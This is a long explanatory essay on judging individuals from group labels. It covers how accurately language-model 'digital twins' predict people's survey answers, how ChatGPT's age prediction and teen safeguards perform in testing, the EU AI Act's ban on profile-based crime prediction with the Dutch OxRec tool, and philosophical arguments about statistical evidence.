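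The data contained some information that the twins did not use, but not much. Hundreds of answers about personality and reasoning are apparently of little use for predicting whether someone will share a particular article. The researchers also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 still gave the best results overall.

Some errors clearly come from the model. The twins tended to answer correctly factual questions that people got wrong. They also gave answers more favorable to algorithms in hiring than their human counterparts did. In one new experiment they did not show a default effect, the tendency to stay with the preselected option, but they showed a strong one in a famous version of the experiment. The model had probably learned the published result, which is a prior about the experiment rather than the person.

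### Twins that did better

Two other projects report much more benefit from personal data. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each on their life stories and their views on society. Participants also filled in surveys and repeated them two weeks later. In the current version, Claude Opus 5.5 plays each person and predicts their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

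The first version became known for a score of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is the twins' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the twins got right. Twins given only demographics scored about 70% on the same measure, so the interview added about 15 points.

Dividing accuracy by people's own consistency is reasonable, because nobody can predict an answer that changes at random. But it also raises the score of a predictor that uses no information about the individual. In the current data, people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, and predicting the most common answer for everybody was right 59.3% of the time. After division, that simple rule would score 75%.

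The other project, Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), used data that had not been collected for building twins. It drew 500 people from a German household panel, which surveys the same households year after year. Three openly available models received up to 766 of each person's answers and predicted 183 others. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.590, three times the correlation in Peng and colleagues' study.

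This table shows how much the personal data added in each study. The German figures are for one model, Qwen 3, answering without written reasoning:

| Study | What counts as accurate | No personal data | Demographics | Richest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Closeness | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Park and colleagues | Exact match | 59.3% (most common answer) | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Closeness or exact match, depending on the question | 65–66% | 70.6% | 76.2% |

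The scores in different rows are not comparable. A twin that misses by one point on a 7-point scale gets 0.83 if close answers earn partial credit and 0 if only exact matches count. Partial credit raises all the scores and brings them closer together.

The studies also calculate correlations differently. Peng and colleagues compare people with one another on a single question, while Park and colleagues' personality scores come from correlating each person's answers with the twin's across traits. Suppose people's average agreement with three statements is 6, 4 and 2. One person answers 7, 4, 1 and another answers 5, 4, 3. A twin that answers 6, 4, 2 for both correlates perfectly with each person's answers, even though its answers don't distinguish between them.

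The personality test results were similar. Park and colleagues' demographic twins had a correlation of 0.73 with people's trait scores, but guessing the sample average for everyone gave the same average error. Zhang and Ma calculated correlations both within a person and across people for the same twins, using data from the participants that Peng and colleagues later drew on. The correlations within a person were medium to large, but those across people were mostly below 0.30 and were no better than chance for about half of the tasks.

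Still, the measure can't explain everything, because Kinzinger and Hartmann calculated their correlation across people, as Peng and colleagues did. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German panel contains more information about what makes each person different. The choice of questions probably matters at least as much. They set aside the 183 test questions at random from the same survey that supplied the twins' data. About two thirds of them concerned migration, housing, work or income, and under 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. A person's other answers about work and housing reveal a lot about such facts. Participants in the American studies, by contrast, faced new situations.

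Park and colleagues' results support this explanation, since their twins did well on some tasks and badly on others. The interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten of the survey questions, even after the researchers removed duplicates, and some basis for inferring answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. But when people played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the richest data did not help. The twins' average error was 0.29, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.28 for guessing the average.

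Park and colleagues also repeated Peng and colleagues' test of whether twins resemble the person or the generic model, which has no personal data. The demographic twins matched the generic model's answers 75% of the time and the person's own answers 61% of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. Several members of the team have a stake in Simile, a company that sells simulations of people. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed but revised the paper afterwards.

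### People the twins fit worst

In Peng and colleagues' study, twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, or political views and religious habits away from the middle. One possible cause is that the model's training text contains less by or about some of these groups. Another is that twins that stay near the middle of a scale make larger errors for people with strong opinions. On a 7-point scale, a twin that answers 4 is off by at most one point for a person who answers 4 or 5, but by three points for a person who answers 7.

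People's inconsistency explains part of the accuracy gap between groups. Park and colleagues' participants differed in how often they agreed with their own earlier answers, by 3.5 percentage points between the most and least consistent education groups. The accuracy gap between education groups was 6.9 points for demographic twins and 2.7 points for twins with interviews and surveys. For religious attendance, the interviews and surveys widened the gap from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

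### When demographics say enough

How much a label helps also depends on the subject. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) used votes from a debating website where 5,775 people had agreed or disagreed with statements on topics ranging from God to chess. Nine small open models predicted each person's later votes from demographics, earlier votes, or both. The study scored the predictions with F1, which here weights recognising agreement and disagreement equally, so guessing gets about 50%.

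| Information given to the models | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5% |
| Demographics | 56.0% |
| Earlier votes | 56.5% |
| Both | 57.8% |

Overall, knowing somebody's age, religion and politics was almost as useful as knowing about 16 of their opinions. In politics and religion, demographics improved predictions a lot and earlier votes added little, but the demographics included the person's declared political and religious ideology, which comes close to stating the answer. For cars, travel, sport and entertainment, the earlier votes helped more. In some categories, adding demographics to the votes made predictions worse, so the model was relying on demographics at the expense of better evidence.

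Labels also predict poorly when members of the same group differ sharply. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, built twins of Europeans over 50 from either seven demographic facts or about 175 survey answers. One question asked how likely the person was to be working full-time after age 63. Many people put the chance very low and many others very high, but the demographic twins mostly gave answers in the middle, where few real people were. Their correlation with the real answers was 0.08, against 0.28 for the twins built from survey answers.

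An average error would not reveal this problem. If half of a group answer 0% and half answer 100%, a twin that always answers 50% is wrong by 50 points every time. A twin that always answers 0% is wrong by 100 points half the time, so its average error is also 50 points. Garzón and colleagues therefore compared the whole distributions of answers. Over 15 questions, matching the distribution of people's answers would require changing about 42% of the demographic twins' answers, but only 28% of the answers from twins with survey data. Even the twins with survey data gave too few extreme answers. Both kinds also correctly answered a compound interest question too often, since many real respondents get it wrong.

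### When the prior about the group is wrong

Shrinking an uncertain estimate towards a group average helps only if the average is roughly right. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested this for 16 identities with 3,200 people and four models from 2023. They asked people open questions on topics such as immigration or what life is like as a member of their group. They also asked outsiders to answer as they imagined a member would, and had the models answer in the role of a member. Then they compared the models' answers with those of the members and the outsiders.

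The models' answers often resembled the outsiders' more than the members'. This was most consistent for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, and for White people on the question about life as a member of the group. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it brought up "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". It treated the label as relevant to everything the person thinks, much as strangers do when they take hold of Adam's wheelchair.

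The researchers trace this to the training data. People rarely state their identity when they write, so a phrase such as "a blind person" appears mostly in text about blind people, much of it written by others. This gives the model a prior centred in the wrong place. The models' answers also varied too little within each group, which the researchers call flattening. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, which works against less common views and makes the prior too narrow.

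Using a name that suggests an identity, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man" often brought the model's answers closer to those of real members of the group. Names appear next to what people write about themselves, so they may lead the model to draw on that writing. Some of the difference remained, and names cannot help with identities they don't suggest, such as impaired vision.

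Inventing more detail doesn't help either. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports that more detailed persona descriptions made simulated answers more progressive and less like the public's. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe the same effect when a language model writes the descriptions. Such a description contains only what the model already associates with the label, even though it looks like evidence about an individual.

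### What the errors cost

Errors about individuals matter less to a researcher studying public opinion if they cancel out, but the twins' errors often don't. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from people's by about a third of a standard deviation. They estimate that this makes a whole panel of twins about as informative about the average as ten real people.

Experiments planned with twins could also be far too small. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, demographic twins exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the twins with the richest data by a factor of 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on an effect 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

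Errors cannot cancel out when a twin acts for one person. Peng and colleagues mention proposals for twins that negotiate or date on someone's behalf. A company that uses twins to decide which customers to contact first needs only a rough ranking, and a mistake wastes a call. But a twin negotiating a woman's salary needs an accurate estimate of the lowest offer she would accept. If it substitutes what people of her age and education usually accept, she may end up with a job she would have turned down.

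## ChatGPT's age prediction: one label that sets a user's safeguards

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has an age prediction system that guesses whether a user is under 18. The guess determines which safeguards the account gets. The system has to guess only this one fact about a user, while a digital twin has to guess hundreds of a person's answers.

ChatGPT's age prediction uses behaviour to predict a user's label, whereas most of the earlier systems used a label to predict behaviour. It then gives everyone with that label the same protections. It can fail by choosing the wrong label, or by choosing the right one for a person who needs something those protections don't provide.

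### How an account gets its label

Users who give an age between 13 and 17 go straight into the teen version. For other accounts, OpenAI uses a prediction model that it began rolling out in January 2026. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the model may use the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they are active, other usage patterns, and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age as a signal.

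OpenAI describes the prediction as an extra safety check, which can put an account in the teen version even if its owner entered an adult birth date. This makes sense because teenagers who want the adult version have a much clearer reason to enter a false birth year than adults do.

The other signals are typical of teenagers but not unique to them. Such a model might estimate that a maths teacher who spends her afternoons on eighth-grade algebra is about 13. Observing her for longer would not necessarily correct the estimate, because she does the same thing every afternoon.

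If the model moves her account into the teen version, she can keep using ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends her an email and a prompt to verify her age. A company called Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once she has verified her age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account.

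### What the label changes

OpenAI launched the current teen version, ChatGPT for Teens, on 18 August 2026. It shows no ads and reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content that promotes extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It reminds them to take breaks and encourages them to work through homework instead of copying answers.

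Parents are involved only if they and their teenager link their accounts. They can then block ChatGPT at certain hours and be notified if OpenAI detects a serious risk, such as self-harm. OpenAI also announced notifications about eating disorders in August and started them on 10 September.

### Why many flagged users are adults

Suppose that 10% of users are minors, and that the system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. Out of 1,000 users, the result is:

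| | Flagged as under 18 | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All users | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A third of the flagged accounts (45 of 135) belong to adults, although the system classifies 95% of adults correctly. There are nine times as many adults as minors, so even a small error rate among adults produces many mistakes.

The example's 10% share of underage users is probably not far off. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from early 2026, puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, and ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users. The same article gives the only error rate that seems to be public. At times, the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, close to the example's 10% error rate. If that rate applied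 to all underage users, about 12 million a week would be misclassified. The real number could be much lower, since minors who give their true age don't depend on the prediction.

No comparable figure for adults seems to be public, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen version and objected to giving up privacy to get out.

Adults may well make up more than a third of flagged users. Minors who give their true age are already in the teen version, so the model mainly has to find minors who registered as adults, and they hold a smaller share of the accounts that list an adult age. If only 3% of these accounts belong to minors and the error rates stay the same, the system flags 27 minors and about 49 adults per 1,000 accounts, so nearly two thirds of the flagged users are adults.

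### Which mistake does more harm

An adult placed in the teen version loses some content and features, and has to show her face or ID to a company she may not know. For most people this is annoying but reversible. A 14-year-old placed in the adult version loses the default protections, and some of the harms they guard against are irreversible.

An adult mistaken for a teenager has a reason to complain when she can't get what she asks for, but a teenager mistaken for an adult has no such reason if he wanted the adult version. Parents can't correct the label either. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, if OpenAI wrongly tells a linked teenager's parents that the protections are about to end because the teenager is turning 18, only the teenager can verify their age.

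These differences are good reasons to protect someone whose age is uncertain. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) ranks teen safety above privacy and freedom when they conflict, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's New Age Radar* reports that the system errs on the side of caution when it isn't confident. Uber's test car, by contrast, assumed that objects it couldn't identify would stand still.

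How far OpenAI should lower the threshold depends on how many more adults it would restrict for each additional minor it protects. Suppose the new threshold caught 98% of minors but flagged 15% of adults. Per 1,000 users in the first example, it would protect 8 more minors and restrict 90 more adults. By the same reasoning as the rule for when a robot should slow down, this is worth doing if missing a minor is more than about 11 times as bad as restricting an adult. That seems plausible while the restriction is mild. If OpenAI barred minors from ChatGPT altogether, as some critics want, wrongly flagged adults would lose the whole service until they proved their age, and the same threshold would be harder to justify.

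### Accounts that stayed in the adult version

The main independent test of these safeguards is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October 2026. It covers more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the August launch and rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US group that assesses technology for families. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

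To test age prediction, the institute's staff registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and used them as young teenagers might. Over seven days, during and after school hours, they sent about 1,000 prompts about locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents. They also wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT didn't move any of the accounts to the teen version.

The age shaped the chatbot's replies but did not change the account's label. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026), Fowler, who works with the institute, describes the chatbot reassuring a tester about how differently people develop at 13. A parent who read such replies might assume that the teen protections were on.

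OpenAI told Axios that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) adds that users get some extra protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than in the teen version. The test lasted only half as long as the system may need. The testers also weren't 13, so the model may have classified them correctly from signals they didn't think to fake.

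Even so, waiting two weeks fits poorly with erring on the side of caution. If 3% of accounts registered to adults belong to minors, and a minor is 100 times as likely as an adult to write "I'm 13", one such message raises the probability that the user is a minor from 3% to 76%. OpenAI could then switch the protections on while it collects more evidence. Some adults will write the message as a joke or on behalf of a child, but they can verify their age.

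### Right label, missed danger

The institute's other main test used accounts with the right label. Its staff created more than a dozen accounts with teenage birth dates and linked each one to a parent's account. They played four teenagers in crisis, aged 13 to 17, for between a few minutes and an hour. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old who had already hurt herself, spent 15 minutes talking about doing it again. Others discussed suicide or hiding an eating disorder. All of them were explicit from the first few messages, and no parent's account received an alert.

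Alerts did arrive in the institute's longer tests, which ran for weeks. Before the August launch, one account produced two alerts. The first came three hours after a crisis-level message on its topic, and the second came three days after. After the launch, another account also produced two, each within an hour of testing on its topic. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the second result sound worse than it was. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of the 450 prompts called for a crisis resource, and nobody would want a separate alert for each of them. A fairer criticism is that neither alert gave the time of the conversation, and that no more alerts came as testing continued.

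The institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a message is. OpenAI instead says that most of the testing may have finished before the two accounts were linked. Linking can take several hours because OpenAI checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. It says it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once accounts are linked.

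Both explanations fit most of the results, because the accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations and had presumably also been linked for weeks, while the new accounts had neither. New accounts linked for longer than the roughly three hours OpenAI says it needs help distinguish the two explanations. The institute had some of these, and they produced no alerts either, which counts against OpenAI's explanation, but the institute doesn't say how many it had.

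A better test would use an account that has been linked for months and used only for homework, then have its owner mention suicide for the first time. Many real teenagers are in this position. The institute suspects they are no better protected than the new accounts it tested, but it didn't check this.

### Safeguards for a group and for one person

Some safeguards depend only on the label. If ChatGPT refuses sexual roleplay with everyone under 18, that protects a 15-year-old regardless of her state of mind. These safeguards worked fairly well in the institute's tests. ChatGPT turned down requests for romantic and sexual roleplay and generally gave no instructions for self-harm. It was less reliable when a tester was indirect. When asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as a partner would. It also sometimes refused a violent scene and then narrated it anyway.

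Other safeguards work only if the system notices what is happening to one person. The label can decide that a parent should hear about a crisis, but it can't reveal that there is one. The institute ran the same 201 prompts, all of which its psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource, before and after the August launch:

| Share of replies that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
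| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Advice to tell a trusted adult, which suits nearly any teenager, became more common. Responses that depend more on the particular danger became rarer and were poorly matched to need. The share of depression replies that included a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, yet ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD, though none of them called for one.

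The drop in questions may matter more. Before the launch, nearly all replies to these prompts contained a question, usually to check whether the user was in immediate danger. Afterwards, 13% did. Asking is an easy way to get evidence about the individual user, and a teenager's answer could show that an ambiguous message is an emergency. The institute can't tell whether the teen version caused these changes, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds.

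OpenAI disputes this finding. It told Axios that its own, larger dataset shows an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s over the period. Both results can be true, because the share of serious messages that get a hotline can fall while the total rises, if more teenagers discuss a crisis or if ChatGPT offers hotlines more often where they aren't needed.

Detecting individual danger is harder than predicting age, because acute danger is much rarer than being under 18. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 linked teenagers are in acute danger in a given week, and that a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 999 teenagers who are not in danger, so about 92% of its warnings are false. This is one reason to have people check the warnings before anyone contacts a parent, and OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes a small, specially trained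 team that does this. The false warnings are also a reason to wait for more evidence, but waiting delays help when the first message is already explicit.

A false alarm can frighten a family and make a teenager less willing to talk, but a correct alert can also do harm. One of the institute's invented teenagers, a 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father, tells ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. Alerting parents relies on the prior that parents will help, which is usually right. In her case, the conversation contains evidence against that prior, and the safest response might be to involve a different adult.

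"Under 18" is also a coarse label. The institute found no meaningful difference between how ChatGPT treated a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. After the launch, ChatGPT's replies about mental health were about half as long but harder to read, and their average reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. That level may suit a 17-year-old, but a 13-year-old in a crisis could struggle with it.

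### Adults outside the label

The teen protections end at 18, but the risk of suicide or an eating disorder continues into adulthood. Adults can also become dependent on a chatbot. According to The Decoder's summary, one of OpenAI's wellbeing advisers cited users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, while arguing against a planned mode that would allow erotic chats for adults. OpenAI postponed that mode indefinitely in March 2026. Age prediction doesn't help at-risk adults, because correctly classifying them as adults leaves them without the teen protections.

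OpenAI's main safeguard for them is Trusted Contact, which it announced on 7 May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend, relative or other person whom OpenAI may notify about serious self-harm concerns. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults* (Tarre, 2026) reports that this person has to accept the invitation within a week. If the software detects a possible danger, trained staff review the case and decide whether to notify the contact.

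heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. The notification mentions that the user discussed self-harm in a worrying way but includes nothing they wrote. Users can change or remove their contact at any time.

This suits adults better than an automatic alert to a relative would, because users choose the contact themselves and know which of their relatives would help. That avoids the problem of the abusive father. But people have to set it up before they need it, and the most isolated may have nobody to name. According to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature* (2026), crisis services, local helplines and emergency guidance remain as separate safeguards. For an adult who hasn't named a contact, protection depends on whether ChatGPT detects the danger during the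 conversation and whether the person follows its advice.

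## The European ban on predicting crime from profiles, and the case for judging people as individuals

When the police label someone a likely offender, the label can lead to searches, surveillance or time in custody. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that use a person's profile alone to predict whether they will commit a crime. A category-based prior therefore cannot be the only basis for such a prediction, however accurate it is.

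### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(d) forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that assesses a person's risk of committing a crime if the assessment rests "solely" on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. *Recital 42* bases the ban on the presumption of innocence. Under the recital, people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour", and never only on predictions from characteristics such as nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt or type of car.

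Police forces sometimes build a profile of typical offenders from past cases. A system that applies such a group profile to a particular person is profiling that person, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* quotes a Commission official as saying the guidelines are not legally binding, so courts may interpret the Act differently.

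Much depends on the word "solely". A police force could try to escape the ban by adding one token fact to a profile. The Commission therefore requires any additional element to be "real, substantial and meaningful", and suggests that verifiable facts established beforehand are the most likely to qualify. It gives examples on both sides:

| Use of AI | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police predict terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Yes | Nothing but a profile |
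| Police score children for future violence using the risk levels of their siblings, friends and parents | Probably | The score can rise because of what other people did |
| A tax authority looks for criminal fraud using double nationality, place of birth and number of children | Normally | No reasonable suspicion of any particular person |
| Police use number-plate records and place-based predictions on two suspects who discussed buying arms online | No | Verifiable facts already support the suspicion |
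| A judge consults a risk tool at a detention hearing | No | The tool supports the judge's own assessment |
| Software scores city districts for burglary | No | It assesses no individual |

The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a list from the German regulator, adds police software that predicts riots or terrorism from biometric data alone.

The two examples with suspects and a judge fall under an exception for systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. This condition applies to the human's assessment and not to the software's inputs, so the software can still profile people. In the Commission's detention example, the tool is trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases, along with factors such as age group, income and employment.

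Systems used by law enforcement under this exception count as "high-risk", so the people who oversee them need the training and authority to disregard the output. The Commission also cites a 2022 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice on software that screens airline passengers for links to terrorism and other serious crime. The court required a person to review every match individually, using objective criteria.

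### Gaps in the ban

In March 2022, while the Act was still a draft, Fair Trials, European Digital Rights and dozens of other campaign groups called for a ban on all predictive systems in policing and criminal justice. The final ban is much narrower, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that it does not prohibit crime prediction entirely.

One large gap in the ban is place-based prediction. Software that scores districts still affects individuals, because police who patrol a district more heavily will stop more of the people who live there. If the software adds the district's score to a resident's profile, the Commission treats the prediction as person-based, but the ban doesn't apply when an officer, rather than the software, makes that connection.

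The ban also does not cover administrative offences, so a tax authority may use AI to look for irregular returns even if the checks then turn up evidence of a crime. The Act's separate ban on social scoring can still apply if the data come from unrelated parts of people's lives. A company may also profile customers to protect its own money, unless the law requires it to look for particular crimes, as it requires banks to look for money laundering. The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security.

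Enforcement of the ban has barely begun. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the enforcement rules for banned practices apply only from 2 August 2026, and in May member states were still choosing the authorities that would apply them. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of banned practices, largely because they had little experience with it. No fine or order under Article 5(1)(d) seems to have become public by early December 2026. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether and how much its own public authorities, the main users of crime prediction, can be fined.

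### OxRec, a tool that fell under the exception

From 2018 until February 2026, the Dutch probation service used a tool called OxRec to estimate whether suspects and convicted people would offend again. The estimates appeared in its advice to prosecutors and courts. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, describes how the tool worked. A probation officer entered thirteen facts, including sex, age, earlier violent crime, education, income, drug misuse and a score for the person's neighbourhood. Each answer raised or lowered a total, and in a model of this type

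rate of reoffending ∝ exp(total)

For violent crime, drug misuse added 0.4117, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5. Being a woman subtracted 1.364, which cuts the rate to about a quarter. OxRec converted the result into a percentage and a label. For any reoffending within two years, "low" meant below 30%, "medium" 30% to 50%, and "high" above 50%.

The inspectorate concluded that, at first sight, OxRec met the definition of a banned system because it predicted crime by profiling. The ban did not apply because a probation officer made the final assessment, which did not rest on profiling alone.

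It is hard to establish how independent that assessment was. The service used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and the officer's judgement matched the tool's result in 78% of cases. A match doesn't prove that the officer copied the tool, since an accurate officer and an accurate tool would often agree. But officers saw OxRec's result immediately before they entered their own, and a training podcast compared their unaided judgement to tossing a coin. Some officers told the inspectorate that the tool could decide doubtful cases. Still, officers departed from its result more than 9,000 times a year.

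OxRec's formula is based on data from 37,100 Swedish prisoners released before 2010. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons and 6,329 on probation. Such tools are usually measured by how often they give a higher score to a random person who reoffended than to a random person who didn't. Random guessing would give 50%. The inspectorate puts OxRec's figure at 75% in Sweden and 68% in the Netherlands. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found 71% among 1,770 people.

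The probation service then swapped two formulas in its software, so the software scored prisoners as if they had not been in prison and everyone else as if they had. Nobody noticed for seven years. To measure the effect of this and other faults, the inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers, about 2.9 million, through the faulty version and a correct one. For reoffending of any kind, the faulty version gave 21% of the combinations the wrong label, and about two thirds of these labels were too low. The share of real people with a wrong label could be higher or lower, because some combinations are much more common than others.

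The service's version also left out severe mental illness, such as psychosis, which raised the risk score in the original. It treated everyone as free of such illness, and an officer who knew that someone was ill had no way to enter it. As in the Uber crash, the software could not use available evidence about the individual.

The service has paused OxRec. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) told parliament on 12 February that the pause began that day and that the tool would return once improved. A memo from the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) gives the inspectorate's criticism as the reason, so the service was responding to the faults, not applying the ban.

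The probation service and the inspectorate disagree about whether the Act applies to OxRec. The service argued that OxRec isn't AI because it doesn't keep learning, while the inspectorate replied that it is AI because it learned its formula from data. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, published in a Dutch law journal in July 2026, discusses the question. The service also uses three tools for male sex offenders that the inspectorate does not count as AI, because people worked out the scoring rules. On that reading, a points table drawn up by hand could use every trait listed in Recital 42 and stay outside the Act, though data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

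### The gatecrasher case

OxRec can easily be criticised for its faults, but that leaves the harder question of whether a court could fairly hold a person's profile against them if the predictions were accurate. Philosophers have examined this question using a much simpler case in which everyone agrees on the numbers.

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. No tickets were issued, and no witness can say who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one of the spectators for the price of admission. In a civil case they only have to show that their claim is more likely true than false, and the probability that this man didn't pay is 50.1%, yet a verdict against him seems wrong.

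Even if 900 of the 1,000 had climbed the fence, raising the probability from 50.1% to 90%, a verdict against a spectator picked from the crowd would still seem wrong to many people. Cohen also points out that the same evidence applies equally to everyone present, so the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and collect 1,000 admission fees, although 499 people had already paid.

A court that only wanted to make as few mistakes as possible should rule against everybody. That would wrong the 499 who paid, but ruling for everybody would let off the 501 who didn't, which is two more mistakes. An objection to ruling against everybody must therefore rest on something other than the number of errors.

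### Thomson's demand for a causal link

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argues that the headcount lacks the right causal connection to what this man did. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Before a court makes somebody pay, it needs more than a high probability. It needs some guarantee that, if its verdict is right, this is not just luck.
2. Only evidence with a suitable causal connection to the disputed fact can provide that guarantee.
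3. A witness who saw the man on the fence provides it, because his climbing caused the witness to believe that he climbed. The headcount does not, because it would fit just as well if he had paid and somebody else had climbed.
4. A court should therefore not rule against him on the headcount alone.

In Bayes' rule, the headcount supplies only the prior. The testimony is individuating evidence, because its likelihood depends on what this particular man did.

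Thomson's demand resembles the AI Act's exception, which requires facts "directly linked to a criminal activity". Her demand needs some adjustment for predictions, because a crime that hasn't happened yet can't have caused any evidence. But the evidence and the crime can still have a common cause. A man's plan to commit an armed robbery may lead him to look for guns online now and carry out the robbery later. This would explain why the Commission accepts the online conversations in its example but not the type of car.

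The causal test doesn't match the recital exactly. Debt can cause theft, so a person's debts may be causally connected to a future crime. Thomson's defenders could reply that debt causes theft in only some people and that nobody knows whether this person is one of them. But the same is true of the online conversations, since some people who talk about buying guns never rob anyone. The difference between debts and these conversations therefore looks more like one of degree.

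### Schauer's reply, and an answer about incentives

Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence depends on generalisations, including the kind that courts call direct. A witness's statement is evidence only because people with similar eyesight, at a similar distance and in similar light, are usually right about what they saw. A court that relies on the statement is therefore relying on the record of a group. If direct evidence and evidence from profiles both work this way, calling the first "individual" gives no reason to prefer it.

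Suppose witnesses of this kind are right 80% of the time. If one says the man climbed the fence, the probability that he did rises from 50.1% to 80%. At the rodeo with 900 gatecrashers, the headcount alone gives a probability of 90%. Many people would accept a verdict based on the witness and reject one based on the headcount, although verdicts based on the headcount would be wrong half as often.

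Schauer does not defend every profile. He accepts that officials may have to ignore a trait such as race even when it has some predictive value, partly because people tend to give it too much weight. He thinks objections to a particular profile must rest on its effects, not merely on the fact that it generalises.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offer a way to grant Schauer's premise and still distinguish the two cases, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They ask whether the evidence would probably have been different if the man had paid. This matters to the law because people need a reason to obey it. Suppose that a witness always comes forward, and that courts accept both kinds of evidence:

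| Evidence | Chance that he loses if he climbed | Chance that he loses if he paid |
|---|---|---|
| A witness who is right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% |
| A headcount with about 900 gatecrashers | 100% | 100% |

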